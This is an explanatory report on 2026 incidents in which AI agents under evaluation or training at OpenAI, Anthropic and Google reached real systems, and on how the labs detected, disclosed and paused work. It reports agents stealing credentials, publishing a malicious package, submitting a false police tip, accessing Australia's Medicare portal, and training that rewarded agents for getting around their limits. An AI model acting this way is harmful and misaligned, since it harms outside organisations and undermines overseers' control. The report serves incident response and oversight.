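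The delay occurred because the automatic stop failed and it was unclear whether a person should step in. An unreliable automatic stop can be worse than none if staff wait for it to work. A simple remedy is to make whoever acknowledges the alert responsible for checking that the run has ended, and for stopping it by hand if it is still going after, say, five minutes.

OpenAI had introduced its 30-minute rule a month earlier. If the rule applied to this alert, the run continued about two hours past the limit. Control Room, the stop mechanism that OpenAI announced in November, addresses the technical part of the problem. The Insider reports that the monitor can now trigger a stop itself, and that every research job using an agent needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.

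Reports give different dates for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September. The later date is more likely, because OpenAI says its pause in training lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

### Faults that sat in the logs for months

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July the company had found three incidents. The earliest was from April, so Anthropic had held evidence of it for about three months before looking.

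Occasional spot checks would probably not have found the three incidents sooner, because they involved only six runs, about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A better approach is to search every run for something that should never happen, such as an internet connection from an environment meant to have none. Anthropic acknowledges that checking for internet access beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

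Anthropic's quick halt prevented new incidents, but it did little to stop the three it had found:

- In one, a model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. None of the four runs stopped after the model recognised that the system was real.
- In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. The package store's own security system removed it after about an hour.
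- In the third, the model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real.

The affected organisations had to replace the stolen credentials and clean their own machines, but the two that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Containment, as defined here, was therefore incomplete a week after the evaluations stopped.

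Anthropic explained in a later alignment assessment that its first scan had missed another set of runs with internet access. It found them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had searched quickly so that it could disclose the incidents soon. Publishing early was right because the victims needed to act, but the company still had to check that its list of runs was complete.

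Members of Congress criticised the delay in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They pointed out that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. They also complained that the company had not given them the information they requested.

#### The false police tip

The incident that Anthropic disclosed in October took 72 days to discover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

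Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated process that submitted it and added another check for future tests. If the process kept running until then, it could have submitted other false forms for ten weeks. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* adds that Anthropic now has tools that automatically detect and block such behaviour, and plans to report further cases as it finds them.

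Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip. The harm was small, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families as well as investigators. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

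### Late notification

OpenAI's agents accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the company told Australia 84 days later, on 10 September. TechRadar doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the access, so it isn't clear whether the delay was in discovering it or in reporting it. OpenAI would have taken 53 days to report the access if it found it on 19 July, when it began its broader investigation, but only one day if it found it on 9 September.

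Better searches would have shortened a delay in discovery, but a delay in notification would have called for a deadline for telling victims. Developers should therefore publish the date they discovered each incident, as Anthropic did for the police tip. Google, which confirmed in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, should do the same.

Late notification also makes it harder for victims to investigate. TechRadar notes that companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australia would have had six days left to save its records of the Medicare access, and the Philadelphia police nine. If Google told the three companies only when it confirmed the breach, their logs from May might have been gone for about a month by then.

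A developer can warn a possible victim before it finishes investigating. A short message giving the date, the systems involved and the account used is enough for the victim to save its logs and revoke credentials. Anthropic notified the organisations in its July disclosure three days after it found the incidents, over a weekend. That was comparatively fast, but anyone with the stolen credentials could have used them in that time.

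### The pauses that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the incidents.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued or returned first | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Output from frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A more limited way to run code | A review of each type of work |
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations | For the largest run, tested safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour |
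| OpenAI, August | Work on its then unreleased model Astra that didn't meet new security rules | Safety and alignment research had priority | A move to better isolated systems |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Certain training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools | Unknown | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no live internet access in training |
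| Anthropic, from 23 July | All cyber evaluations, and later some training | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI had particular reason to pause reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, because its investigation found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits.

OpenAI has not published the total cost of the summer pauses, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives one figure, for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

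OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October, but decided to keep frontier models in training off the internet until it judges its safeguards adequate. The models can instead practise on saved copies of web pages, according to The Hans India. This makes accidents such as the false police tip much less likely, because a tip entered on a saved page can't reach the police, but it also gives the models less practice with websites that respond to what they do.

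OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. NDTV's report on the restart doesn't say whether OpenAI had fixed them before training resumed. OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them, so outside checks like this are valuable, and they would be more valuable before a restart.

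Less is known about Anthropic's pause. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary from an incident database, describes a temporary halt in AI training, stronger security and organisational changes. Anthropic's own post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a narrower pause, in which the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

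### What affected outsiders can do

The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA were of limited use to the victims because they mainly address laboratories. They include revoking credentials that the laboratory controls, but if an agent steals a key to a victim's database, only the victim can revoke that key.

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar also criticises the practices because they recommend that laboratories monitor the model, the harness, the machine and the network but don't mention the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. A victim can't read the agent's reasoning or inspect its harness, and sees little beyond which account logged in, when, and what it changed.

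Suppose a laboratory tells a small charity that an agent used one of its accounts 84 days ago. The charity keeps its logs for 90 days, so it could proceed as follows:

1. Revoke the account's tokens and passwords. At the same time, save all the logs and switch off automatic deletion.
2. List everything the account did since the date the laboratory gave, and for some time before it in case the laboratory is wrong.
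3. Look for anything the agent left behind, such as new connected apps, altered code, published packages or notes to other agents.
4. Replace every other credential that the account could read.
5. Report the intrusion to the authorities and to any service whose accounts the agent misused.

The charity should treat the laboratory's account as a useful lead and check it against its own logs. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and OpenAI was still finding affected organisations long after July. The charity may also have evidence that the laboratory lacks, because the laboratory can see the command its agent sent, but only the charity's systems show whether the command worked.

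Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI, which told ABC News that the case is "completely without merit". These legal actions may eventually produce a fuller timeline, but far too late to help a victim contain an incident.

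Victims also need to be easy to contact. Most of the organisations in these incidents had no contract with the laboratory whose agent reached them, so TechRadar's recommendation to put notification terms in contracts with suppliers of agents wouldn't have helped them. A public security address that somebody reads every day would be more useful, and costs almost nothing.
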